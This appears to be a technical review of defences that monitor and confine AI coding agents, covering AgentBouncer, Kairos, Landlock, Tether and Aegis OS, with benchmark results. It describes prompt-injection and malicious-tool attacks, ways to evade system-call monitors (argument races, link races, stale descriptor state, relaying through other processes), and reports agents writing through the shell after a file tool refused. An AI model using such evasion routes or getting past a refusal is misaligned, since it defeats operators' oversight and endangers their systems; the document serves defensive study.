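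Four sources can settle a request, and AgentBouncer consults them in a fixed order:

```python
def decide(request, context):
    if request in exact_cache:
        return exact_cache[request]
    if profile.covers(request):
        return profile.decision(request)
    if promoted.covers(request):
        return "allow"
    verdict, parent = ask_model(request, context)
    exact_cache[request] = verdict
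    if verdict == "allow" and parent:
        promoted.add(parent, request)
    return verdict
```

The exact cache holds the model's earlier decisions from the same run. AgentBouncer doesn't reuse them for another task, because installing a system program may require access that editing documentation does not.

The profile is a list of fixed rules that the operator can adjust. The default version has 60 rules, all of which allow actions such as running programs in `/bin`, reading the shared libraries in `/lib` or stopping a process that the tool itself started. Each rule applies to a resource and everything beneath it. If the operator adds a rule that denies a request, that rule overrides any others that allow the request.

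Promotion extends one approval to a whole folder. When a test run writes its first temporary file, the model can allow that write and also mark the file's folder as safe. Later writes to that folder go through without another query to the model. The model is instructed to mark a folder as safe only if everything in it is equally safe.

For the remaining requests, the model judges how safe the action is and how necessary it is for the task. It denies anything unsafe, even if the task seems to require it, and allows anything safe and clearly necessary. Between these cases, the less clear the need, the more clearly safe the action must be. For example, the model allows a scratch file in `/tmp` even if its purpose is unclear, because the file can hardly do harm.

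A denied system call returns a permission error, and the tool keeps running. AgentBouncer adds a note about the model's denials to the tool's output, so the agent can find out why something failed.

AgentBouncer combines two checks on network access. At the system call level, it allows connections only to the machine itself and to its own proxy, which forces all outbound traffic through the proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and turns each into an access request, with the HTTP method as the operation and the full URL as the resource. The model also receives the request's body. If a program uses the proxy for another kind of connection, the model receives only the destination and port.

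In the tests, the tools ran in a container separate from the agent and AgentBouncer, so they couldn't switch the monitor off. On a developer's own machine, the operator has to add records that deny access to AgentBouncer itself.

### A patch checker that deletes a system file

In one test attack, the agent has access to a tool called `validate_patch`, which is supposed to check that a code change has the right format. The tool does this but also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that stores the passwords and administrators of user groups. Nothing in the tool's name, arguments or output mentions the deletion.

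AgentBouncer starts checking system calls when the agent calls the tool. It immediately allows the tool to open `/dev/null` because a profile record covers that call. The tool then tries to delete `/etc/gshadow` with `unlink`. No cache entry or record covers this, so AgentBouncer queries the model, which classifies the deletion as harmful and unrelated to checking a patch. The kernel returns an error instead of deleting the file, and the agent finishes the user's task.

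The other defences in the comparison failed in different ways. AgentSpec, which matches tool calls against hand-written rules, missed the attack and refused seven harmless calls. One classifier-based defence avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious tool. AgentSentinel, which monitors system events as they happen, detected the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file was gone.

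### Results on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel took 17 categories of harmful code from an existing collection and wrote five variations of each, which gave 85 attack goals. They paired each goal with a real bug-fixing task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues, and delivered it by four routes:

- an instruction inserted into the task description
- a malicious tool such as `validate_patch`
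- a harmful script already on the machine, which the task description presents as a required check
- code in the repository that runs when the agent imports the project or runs its tests.

The evaluation used 340 attacks in total. The agent, mini-swe-agent, could run any shell command, and both it and AgentBouncer used GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers compared AgentBouncer with six baselines, including the agent without any defence. They also ran the 85 tasks without attacks to measure how much each defence disturbed normal work.

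| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, by fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | – |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, by a classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
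| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and web requests, before they take effect | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer and the undefended agent differ by little more than one completed task out of 85, which is probably due to chance. The same is probably true of AgentSentinel's slightly higher figure. The reduction in successful attacks is far too large to be due to chance, though the 340 attacks are variations on only 17 categories. The researchers had to adapt two of the baselines to an agent that works through a shell, which may have put those baselines at a disadvantage.

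AgentBouncer denied at least one system call in 3.42 percent of harmless tool calls, but few of those tool calls failed. Many commands that list files try to read `/etc/passwd` to turn user numbers into names. If the read fails, they print the numbers instead. A monitor that can only refuse or kill the whole command would have prevented the listing.

On average, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to a task that took the undefended agent about a minute. It called the model for only 7.8 of the 28,167 decisions per task, while the profile settled 96.69 percent of all decisions. Joos and Pradel calculated that calling the model for every request would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. The low overhead depends on the profile and the caches, which do not take a request's purpose into account.

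### Why 36 attacks still succeeded

The remaining 10.59 percent is 36 attacks. Joos and Pradel's analysis suggests that these resulted from wrong decisions, and it shows no sign of missing coverage. Most of these attacks aimed for a step that is not clearly harmful alone, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. AgentBouncer received the request, and the model allowed it. Some of these decisions are debatable, since an operator might also permit the read if nothing leaves the machine.

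In other cases, the model had too little information. Five of the 20 attacks that wrote malicious code to `~/.bashrc` succeeded because a file request contains the path but not the text that the program will write. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model this text. But a program opens a file before writing to it, so the monitor would also have to check the write or hold the change back, as *Kairos* does.

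The caches account for two of the 36. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read of a processor setting and extended the approval to all of `/sys`, a folder of kernel information. The malicious tool later read a different setting there, and AgentBouncer allowed it without querying the model. This also counts as a wrong decision, because the request reached the monitor.

This reading is supported by a test without the model, in which AgentBouncer denied every request that the profile didn't allow and no attack succeeded. If an attack had used a route outside AgentBouncer's control, it should still have worked. But the agent completed only 8.24 percent of the attack-free tasks in this configuration, so it may have given up before reaching some of the attacks. With that reservation, AgentBouncer appears to cover all or nearly all of the attacks in the test. In the notation used for Claude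 Code's auto mode, $e$ is close to 1 and $m$ is about 0.11, counting only the 335 attacks that the agent attempted.

AgentSentinel fails in the opposite way. It doesn't monitor requests to kill unrelated processes, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded. It also receives less information about the network than AgentBouncer, whose proxy supplies the full web address and request body. AgentSentinel's model classified the attacker's connection as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. In one attack, a script tried to read a configuration file and post it to an outside server. AgentBouncer allowed the read in three of the four routes but denied the upload in all four.

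Attackers can also target the model that judges requests. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode doesn't receive the agent's explanations, but AgentBouncer's model does, along with the task description. Attacks that inserted text into the task description succeeded in 14.12 percent of cases, compared with 7.06 percent for the two other routes. Most of the successful attacks again involved actions without obvious harm.

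The operator's rule about `ci/deploy.yml` would need explicit protection. AgentBouncer instructs the model to allow access to files in the working directory, and Joos and Pradel acknowledge that an action may not appear unsafe if it takes effect only when a later automated job runs the code. The model would therefore probably allow an edit to the deployment file. The operator can prevent this with a profile record that denies writes to the whole `ci/` folder. AgentBouncer checks the profile before the promoted folders, so promoting the repository wouldn't override the record.

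### When the arguments change after the check

The attacks used to test AgentBouncer check whether it recognises harmful actions, but not whether a program can get approval for one action and then perform another. System call monitors have been known to have this weakness for decades.

To open a file, a program puts the path into its own memory and gives the kernel the address of that memory. The kernel doesn't copy the path until it needs it. If the monitor reads the path first, another part of the program can change it in between:

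1. One thread of `tidy_repo` asks to open the path `src/notes.txt` for writing.
2. The kernel pauses that thread and notifies the monitor.
3. The monitor reads the path from the tool's memory and approves the request.
4. A second thread, which is still running, overwrites the path with `ci/deploy.yml`.
5. The kernel resumes the call, reads the path and opens `ci/deploy.yml`.

This is an argument race. Garfinkel notes that it generally affects only arguments that the kernel has to fetch from memory, such as paths and network addresses, because the kernel copies simple numbers immediately. A second thread or process must also be able to change that memory. An agent that misunderstands its task won't cause this race by accident, but anyone who writes a malicious tool can start a second thread. If a language model decides whether to allow the call, the second thread has plenty of time to change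 the argument. AgentBouncer's model, for example, took 3.3 seconds per request on average.

The seccomp feature that passes calls to another process has this weakness. Its Linux manual page, *seccomp_unotify(2)*, states that the feature "can not be used to implement a security policy". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this warning after a report from Jann Horn of Google. The danger arises when the supervising process tells the kernel to continue with the original call. According to the manual, the supervisor should do this only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block the call if its arguments were changed.

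The supervisor can avoid the race by copying the path, opening the file itself, and giving the program a file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. Changing the original path then has no effect, because the kernel never carries out the original call. Since Linux 5.14, the supervisor can hand over the descriptor and answer the call in one step. The method suits calls that open files or connections, and a supervisor can also create a directory on a program's behalf. It can't make the call that replaces a running program with a new one, because that call replaces the code of the process that makes it.

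Joos and Pradel don't discuss argument races or explain how AgentBouncer carries out approved calls. They mention Linux 5.14 as the oldest version that needs no modification, which would fit the safer method but doesn't prove that they use it. They discuss a slower version of the problem, in which an attacker rewrites a script after the model has approved running it, and the exact cache then allows the changed script to run. They argue that the script still needs new system calls to do harm, and that AgentBouncer checks those. This argument holds only if the kernel carries out the same calls that AgentBouncer approved.

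### Other ways to mislead a system call monitor

Copying the arguments doesn't remove every race, because the same path can later lead to a different file. Suppose `src/link` is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file. The monitor follows it to `src/notes.txt` and approves the write. Before the kernel opens the path, another process replaces the link with one that leads to `ci/deploy.yml`.

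Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent this with simple prohibitions. The first forbade programs to create links to protected files, but they could still rename existing links. The second forbade them to create or rename any link, but they could still rename the folders that contain links. The third forbade them to open any path that ended in a link, but a folder earlier in the path could also be a link. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding individual operations could not solve the problem.

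A monitor's record of kernel state can also become outdated. An early version of Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it. A program could then use the `dup2` system call to reassign a permitted connection's descriptor number to a connection of a forbidden type. Janus still had the old type on record, so it approved the next step. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody found the mistake for years. Garfinkel recommends querying the kernel for such information instead of keeping a copy.

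Other programs can carry out a forbidden action on a tool's behalf. For example, a process with access to secrets can pass an open file to one with access to the network, or a background service may read a protected file for any program that requests it. AgentBouncer allows all connections within the machine because they can't carry data out directly. But on a developer's own computer, a program running outside AgentBouncer may accept these connections and forward the data it receives off the machine. The operator has to find such programs and block or supervise them.

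Denying a system call can make a program less secure. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up with the `setuid` call before they handle untrusted data. Garfinkel found that several common server programs never checked whether this call had succeeded, so if a monitor denies it, they keep running with full rights. A monitor should therefore either allow calls that only reduce a program's rights or stop the program when it denies one.

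### Checks inside the kernel

Letting the kernel do the checking is the most reliable way to close the gap between check and use. Janus moved part of the work into a small kernel module, which copied the arguments to protected memory, and both the monitor and the kernel used that copy. This prevented argument races, even with several threads, but not the races involving links and folders.

With Linux Security Modules, which Garfinkel mentioned in 2003 as a coming alternative, the kernel calls a security module at set points before granting access. By the time the kernel checks whether a file may be opened, it has already copied the path and found the file. The module decides on that file and the kernel opens the same one, so changing the path or a link in the meantime doesn't change which file is opened.

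Landlock is a security module that any process can use to restrict itself, without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a process lists the kinds of actions it wants to restrict and then the places where it still allows them. For the repository agent's tools, the rules could amount to this:

```
restrict: write, create, delete, move and truncate files
allow:    all of these beneath src/ and /tmp/
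```

The process then applies the rules to itself before it runs any tool. All its later child processes inherit the rules, and none can remove them. A process can add another layer of rules, but this can only tighten the restrictions, because an action must satisfy every layer.

With these rules, every local program under Landlock gets an error when it tries to open `ci/deploy.yml` for writing. A program also can't give the file a second name under `src/` and edit it there, because Landlock blocks linking or moving a file into a folder where the file would gain rights it lacked before.

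Landlock still leaves several gaps:

- Files that a process opened before applying the rules remain usable, so a host should close them first.
- Landlock can't yet restrict some operations, including changes to a file's owner or permissions.
- Network rules refer to port numbers and not to addresses. If the operator allows port 8080 for a proxy, a tool could contact port 8080 on an attacker's server.
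- Older kernels support fewer restrictions. Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones are available, and his sample code carries on even if Landlock is missing entirely.

The last recommendation suits a developer who wants some extra protection on any machine. An operator who claims complete coverage should instead check the kernel's Landlock version and refuse to start the agent if a required restriction is missing. Otherwise, on a kernel that can restrict only TCP connections, the agent could still send data over UDP.

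Landlock's rules also can't depend on the user's task. Joos and Pradel argue that fixed rules are poorly suited to open-ended work, and cite a test in which the agent completed 8.24 percent of tasks without the model. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the profile didn't allow the agent to write to the repository. An operator who permitted edits under `src/` would probably see far fewer tasks fail. But a task that needs to install a library or change a shell setting would still fail until someone widened the rules.

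Landlock and a monitor like AgentBouncer work well together. Landlock can enforce the few rules that should hold for every task, such as the ban on changing `ci/deploy.yml`, while the monitor checks the remaining actions in context. This also satisfies the condition in the Linux man-pages for letting a call continue, because the kernel still blocks the write to that file if a malicious tool wins the race against the monitor. The race would remain a danger for actions that Landlock allows and only the monitor would deny.

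### Tools on other machines

None of these checks covers a remote tool's actions. If the housekeeping server runs on somebody else's computer, it makes its system calls to that computer's kernel. The operator's kernel handles only the connection to the server. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could give the monitor only the call that the dispatcher already had.

If the server uses its own credential to change `ci/deploy.yml` on the repository's hosting site, neither AgentBouncer nor Landlock has anything to block. To enforce the rule, the operator would have to restrict that credential or protect the file on the hosting site.

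## Checking at the boundary of a sealed environment

A system call monitor has to cover every process that the agent can start or use, and the operator may overlook one. *Kairos*, a paper from October 2026, avoids this problem by treating the agent, its tools and the scripts it writes as one unit and running them all inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The monitor runs on the host machine and checks only what passes between the microVM and the host.

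Coding agents often get past a check by switching to another tool. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini CLI, whose file tool refuses to write outside the project folder. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had refused. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the agent could bypass the rules for its built-in tools with a shell command.

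### Three channels out of the virtual machine

The Kairos prototype connects the virtual machine to the outside through three channels:

- The file channel gives the agent access to the project folder on the host.
- The network channel carries all internet traffic. A firewall rule sends it through a proxy, which decrypts it.
- The control channel is the agent's terminal, which carries the user's task in and the agent's answer out.

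Temporary files, installed programs and everything else inside the virtual machine count as part of the agent, and the monitor ignores them. The design needs no changes to the agent, so it also works with closed-source products.

Whatever crosses a channel is an event:

$$e = (ch,\ dir,\ op,\ obj,\ v).$$

Here $ch$ is the channel, $dir$ the direction (in or out), $op$ the operation, $obj$ the path, address or person at the other end, and $v$ the content. If the repository agent's file tool overwrites the deployment file, the monitor receives an outgoing write on the file channel, with `ci/deploy.yml` as the object and the new text as the content. It receives the same kind of event if `fix.py` or a housekeeping server inside the virtual machine overwrites the file. The tuple has no field for the tool or process, so coverage doesn't depend on which one the agent used.

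A process on the host carries out every file operation. This should also prevent the argument races that affect system call monitors, because a second thread in the virtual machine can't change a request the host has already received. The paper does not test this.

An outgoing event is an effect if releasing it would make it observable outside, as with a file write, a deletion or a network request. For each effect $e_i$, the monitor considers the whole trace of earlier events, $\sigma_{i-1}$, and makes one of three decisions:

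$$\delta(\sigma_{i-1}, e_i) \in \{\text{release},\ \text{refuse},\ \text{defer}\}.$$

An effect takes place if the monitor releases it. If the monitor refuses the effect, it suppresses it permanently and notifies the agent. If the monitor defers, it holds the effect back while the agent continues, and decides later whether to release it. Kairos can therefore suppress an action and insert it afterwards, as Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata can.

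### How the monitor holds an effect

File changes are the easiest to hold:

1. The host presents the project folder to the agent as two layers. The lower layer is the real folder, which the agent can only read. The upper layer stores changes.
2. When the agent writes to a file, the new version goes into the upper layer. The agent can read it back as usual, but the real file stays the same.
3. The monitor logs what each changed file contained before, so that it can undo the changes.
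4. Once it has a decision, the monitor either merges the changes into the real folder or discards them.

This technique, called staging, is older than AI agents. Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, in *Isolated Program Execution*, redirected an untrusted program's file changes to a "modification cache" that other processes could not access. Staging also doesn't require a virtual machine. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that intercepts system calls and redirects writes to a separate folder, whose contents the operator can later commit or discard.

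A network request takes effect as soon as the proxy sends it, so Kairos must hold back the request itself. If the agent needs only a confirmation, for example after posting a status message, the proxy holds the request and returns a stub, a stand-in reply that lets the agent continue. If the agent needs the actual response, for example to read a web page, a stub is useless, so the monitor must decide before the proxy sends the request. The prototype tells these cases apart by HTTP method. It can hold requests that change something, such as POST requests, but decides on GET requests immediately.

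After the first deferral, the agent's later actions may depend on a change that never takes effect. Kairos therefore groups these actions into a speculative scope and commits or discards the whole scope. It must do so before any held effect, or anything derived from a stub, leaves the virtual machine.

The prototype can keep only one scope open because OverlayFS, the Linux file system it uses for the layers, allows one writable layer per mount. If a second effect needs holding, the monitor must decide on the first, which limits how long it can wait for evidence. Zhong and colleagues criticise OverlayFS because its single writable layer mixes the changes from all commands. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps a snapshot after each command, so an agent can undo one command without losing earlier work. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In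 the other 3, the changes remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

Kairos can discard the agent's changes, but if the monitor refuses a held request, the agent's input still contains the stub that reported success. The monitor therefore sends the agent a notice that lists what did not happen and tells it to continue with the rest of the task.

### A hook that reveals its purpose when it runs

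The paper uses the example of a pre-commit hook to show why waiting is useful. A pre-commit hook is a script that the version control program Git runs before it records a change. In the example, Alice asks an agent to set up a repository, and the agent reads a guide that recommends a hook. The guide was written by Eve, an attacker.

1. The agent writes the hook. Its text comes from an untrusted source, so the policy can't approve it. But many legitimate setup guides also install hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. The monitor defers the write and stages the file.
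2. The agent continues and commits its work. Git runs the staged hook inside the virtual machine.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve, and the policy refuses the request.
4. The judge that decides on deferred effects now has evidence of what the hook does, and discards it. Alice's real repository never contained the hook.

A monitor that could only allow or refuse would have had to decide at step 1, when this hook might have looked like a harmless one. If it had allowed the hook and stopped only the theft, the hook would have stayed in the repository.

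The monitor has evidence in this example because the hook does damage before the scope closes. If Eve's script waited a week, the monitor would have no such evidence by the end of the task. Deferral also adds little protection for `ci/deploy.yml`, because the release machine executes the commands in that file after the session. The operator should forbid changes to the file with an explicit rule, which Kairos applies before checking whether to defer.

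### What confinement guarantees

*Kairos* separates two properties. Confinement means that effects leave the virtual machine only through the monitor and only after their release. Authorisation means that the monitor releases the right ones. Confinement provides three guarantees:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
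3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent and the monitor makes poor decisions. They assume that no other channel exists, that the host and monitor are correct and out of the attacker's reach, and that the model provider does not collude with the attacker. They do not cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels such as timing, attacks that only stop the system from working, or harm from the text of the agent's answer.

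The first assumption is that the agent has no other way to act, which is the condition for complete mediation in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. A virtual machine makes this condition much easier to meet, because an engineer can list the connections to the outside instead of every tool and system call. But practical additions can create new connections. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a setup in which tools run in a container with no route to the internet, while the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, stays outside. If a check on the tool call permits a request, the harness sends it for the agent, so a monitor at the container's edge would never receive it. Kairos avoids this by putting the harness inside too.

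*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM for coding agents on macOS, shows how ordinary needs create such connections. Users want to give the agent files from outside the project, so SideKernel has a command to copy them in after the user approves. Users also don't want to log in repeatedly, so after someone's first login in the virtual machine, SideKernel moves the credentials to the host's password store. Each feature adds a path across the boundary, and an operator claiming complete coverage would have to check it.

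Trusting the host means trusting its Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than Anderson thought anyone could verify. The agent can't call the host's kernel directly, so it can reach much less of that code than a program under a system call monitor can. But it could still exploit a flaw in the virtual machine software, the file-sharing code or the proxy.

Trusting the model provider to be honest is not enough. Kairos decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it, since an agent that uses a hosted model can't work otherwise. A hijacked agent might therefore upload a file to the same provider under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect it without the provider's knowledge. The operator could prevent this by having the proxy accept only the operator's own account, or by running the model inside the virtual machine.

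### Deciding what to release

Confinement alone doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access that the operator has granted. For authorisation, Kairos relies on a written policy that names trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor asks three questions about each effect:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid it? If so, the monitor refuses.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source?
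3. May the data in the effect go to this destination?

The monitor releases the effect if the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, and otherwise defers. For example, it releases a request that carries public data to an address in the user's task, but defers the same request if the address came from an email. Under this procedure, the refusal in step 3 of the hook example requires an explicit rule. Without one, the judge would have had to decide on the theft too.

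The monitor can't follow a value through the language model, so it compares what goes out with what came in. A value $x$ counts as trusted if it matches one of the values $T$ that the agent received from trusted sources:

$$D(x,T) \iff \exists\, t\in T:\ \text{norm}(x)=\text{norm}(t),$$

where $\text{norm}$ converts text to lower case and removes spaces. For sensitive data, the monitor searches the outgoing content for fragments of anything sensitive that the agent has read.

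Matching can fail when the agent changes a value's form. If the agent reformats a trusted date, the monitor no longer recognises it and defers a harmless effect. If a hijacked agent encodes a stolen key, the search for sensitive fragments misses it. *Kairos* therefore assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values, though confinement doesn't depend on this. Even if the agent does disguise a value, the monitor still defers requests to any destination the policy doesn't name.

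The judge of deferred effects, which the paper calls the decision oracle, can be a person, another policy program or a language model. In the tests it was GPT-4.1, which received the user's task, the policy, the trace and the origin of each value. The monitor described origins in words, such as the name of the file a value came from, because language models treat a label like "untrusted" as a verdict. If the judge's reply is unreadable, the monitor refuses the effect. The judge can't override an explicit refusal, but it has to read the attacker's text as evidence, which may lead it to release something harmful.

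### Results on three benchmarks

The researchers tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, and on AutoDojo with GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo's attacker uses a language model to rewrite each planted instruction over six rounds until it gets past the defence. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Kairos | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | Tasks completed without attack, Kairos |
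|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0 | 2.7 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| AgentDyn | 37.8 | 1.7 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| AutoDojo | 52.4 | 8.8 | 66.7 | 65.3 |

The small differences in completed tasks are probably due to chance, since AgentDojo has 97 tasks, AgentDyn has 60, and each configuration ran once. The reductions in successful attacks are too large to be due to chance. CaMeL, a framework that fixes its plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, let even fewer attacks succeed on AgentDojo (0.2 percent) but completed only 38.0 percent of the tasks.

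To measure what deferral contributes, the researchers also ran a strict version that refused everything the policy would have deferred to the judge. It completed 42.7 percent of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks, half as many as the full system, and the difference in attack success was within the variation expected between runs. The policy therefore provided most of the security in this test, and the judge allowed the system to complete tasks that the strict version could not. In attack-free runs, the policy released 83 percent of effects without the judge, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest.

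In AutoDojo, the attacks that still succeeded involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's instructions in the document as the user's own. PACE's test against an adaptive attacker left out similar cases. AutoDojo's attacker also learns only whether each attempt succeeded. An attacker who knows the policy and the judge could probably do better, so 8.8 percent is not an upper limit.

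None of these benchmarks tested the virtual machine. Their tools are simulated objects in a program's memory, so the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call and its result into events. These events contained the tool's name and arguments, and the policy stated which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination. At the real boundary, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests. In the notation used for Claude Code's auto mode, the tests measure the rate of wrong decisions $m$ under easier conditions than in practice. They do not measure the coverage $e$, so the claim of complete coverage is based only on the design.

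The researchers found that the real file channel added about 1.9 milliseconds per operation and the real proxy about 1.2 milliseconds per request. These delays are negligible compared with a model's response time, but a build that performs 10,000 operations in the project folder would take about 19 seconds longer. The judge also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 17.7 percent in attack-free runs and 33.6 percent under attack.

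### When held changes conflict with the outside world

Other people can edit the real files while Kairos holds an agent's changes. If the agent edits `src/app.py` in its staged copy and a colleague edits the real file, the monitor would erase the colleague's work by copying the agent's version over it. *Kairos* does not explain how its merge handles this case.

*User-level operating system transactions* (Spinellis, 2009) describes a system that lets users commit or abort a group of file operations together and checks for conflicts at commit. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), which is unrelated to the AEGIS firewall, applies a similar idea to coding agents. Each agent works in its own copy of the repository and asks for approval only before committing. Aegis OS then compares three versions of each changed file: the original, the agent's version and the current one on the host. If the host's file hasn't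 changed, the agent's version replaces it. If both have changed, Aegis OS combines edits to different lines and reports overlapping edits as conflicts.

Two edits to different lines can still combine to break a program, for example if one renames a function and the other adds a call to the old name. Aegis OS can therefore run the project's tests on the merged version before it changes any real file. In Zhao's tests, it caught all 10 conflicts on overlapping lines and all 10 in which edits to different lines broke the program. The sample is small and comes from a single-author preprint, but it shows that an operator can stage files without overwriting other people's work.

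Network requests can't be merged in this way. By the time the monitor sends a held booking request, the last seat may be gone, and the agent has already continued as if it had the seat. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which stages effects at the tool dispatcher, distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from external effects. A system can delay an external effect and check it before release, but after release it can only record the effect or compensate for it, for instance with a refund. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

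Stubs also make tasks harder to finish. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 55.5 percent of tasks under attack without a defence, but 37.1 percent with Kairos. Tasks that continued past one held effect retained 90 percent of their usefulness, compared with 62 percent for those that continued past two or more. Longer tasks may be affected more because the judge approves one effect at a time, so the monitor defers again if a later effect uses the same untrusted value.

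### How little intent crosses the boundary

An email that the dispatcher receives as a call to `send_email` crosses the boundary as a web request. If the proxy decrypts the request, the recipient is still in the content, but a general policy can't identify which field contains it. *Kairos* acknowledges that its rules can refer only to paths, destinations and the values an effect carries. It recommends combining both kinds of check, since a monitor at the dispatcher has more detail about each call and one at the boundary has better coverage.

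*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the missing meaning by observing what happens inside the sandbox. It runs each shell command in a temporary copy of the file system, holds the command's web requests at a proxy and traces its system calls. From the trace, Tether infers simple actions such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that address". It applies the file changes only if its policy permits every action.

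In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report. A check on the command's text would give the same result for both uploads.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software work, using real shell commands. Within the scope of what it models, Tether blocked all 344 sessions containing an attack and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 percent). The perfect score partly reflects tuning, because the researchers refined the policy by testing it on benchmark sessions. Tracing also causes false alarms. A search with `grep -r` opens every file in a folder, so Tether treats the agent as having read any secrets there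 and blocks the agent's later actions.

The scope excludes sessions that depend on background processes, databases or the meaning of what the agent writes. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2 percent of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other required judging the content. For example, no rule about paths and destinations can identify a back door in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

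### What a remote service does with a request

If the housekeeping server runs on another company's machine, Kairos can stop a `tidy_repo` request from leaving the virtual machine, and its guarantees cover that. But once the monitor releases the request, anything the server does with its own credential happens outside the virtual machine and never crosses the boundary.

The prototype's method of holding requests also works poorly for such calls. MCP clients send tool calls to remote servers as POST requests, even if the tool only looks something up. If the monitor defers a call to a remote `search` tool, the prototype's rule would have it return a stub instead of the search results the agent needs. The operator would have to tell the monitor which tools need a real answer, as the researchers did for the simulated tools in their benchmarks. The monitor would then again depend on a description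 of each tool.

An operator can at least limit what the agent does with the operator's own credentials. In Aegis OS, the agent has only a placeholder for each secret. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret only if the destination, the HTTP method and the beginning of the path match what the operator allowed for that secret. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal the real token, or use a token meant for reading bug reports to push a change.

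## Testing whether any action avoids the monitor

Every guarantee described so far depends on the agent having no route around the monitor, which David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. Testing this assumption requires evidence from outside the monitor, because an action that avoids the monitor leaves no entry in its log. The first step is to list the possible routes.

### An inventory of channels

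A list of tools is a poor starting point for this test, because an agent may perform an action without the tool meant for it. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, the developer bengreenberg retells a story from a conference talk, in which an employee wanted to send email through an agent that had no tool for it. The agent found another way by writing its own script in PowerShell, which used Outlook and the employee's access to send the message.

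bengreenberg therefore starts from the action and lists every route to it. For email, these are the MCP tool, a shell script that controls a mail program, a browser already signed in to webmail, and any API token in the agent's environment that permits sending mail. A gateway handles only the first. The list should also record whose identity the mail service receives on each route. The MCP tool may use an account with narrow rights, while the shell and the browser act with everything the employee is allowed to do.

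For the repository agent, the action is a change to `ci/deploy.yml`, either on the operator's machine or on the site that hosts the repository.

| Channel | Example of a route to the file | Component that can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A local program overwrites or replaces the file | A Landlock rule, or a staged copy of the project folder |
| Processes | A tool asks a program outside the sandbox to write the file | A sandbox that blocks contact with other local programs |
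| Network | A script pushes a change to the hosting site | A proxy that is the only way out |
| Protocol messages | A request for a resource makes an MCP server rewrite the file | A gateway with a rule for every type of message |
| Credentials held elsewhere | The housekeeping server pushes a change with its own token | The hosting site |

If the operator can't name a component for a row, that row is a known gap. The hosting site can cover more than the last row, because it can refuse any change to `ci/deploy.yml` that a second person hasn't approved, whichever program or credential sends it. bengreenberg similarly advises having the mail service make the decision for email, because the gateway can't stop traffic that never passes through it.

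Some tools could bypass even a monitor in the operating system. David and colleagues give the examples of kernel modules, which add code to the kernel, and direct access to hardware. The sandbox has to withhold the rights these require.

The components in the third column may not work as the operator expects. In 2026, AI labs disclosed that agents had reached live systems from test environments the labs believed were isolated. An entry such as "no route to the internet" is an assumption until someone tests it by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment.

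### Denying everything

The simplest test is to set the monitor to deny every request and look for effects that still occur. For the repository agent, it could run as follows:

1. The operator records the starting state, including a hash of every project file, the running processes and the latest changes on the hosting site.
2. The monitor denies everything from this point on.
3. A script attempts the forbidden change once by each route in the inventory, followed by a selection of ordinary actions.
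4. The operator compares the final state with the starting state and checks the network traffic recorded outside the sandbox.

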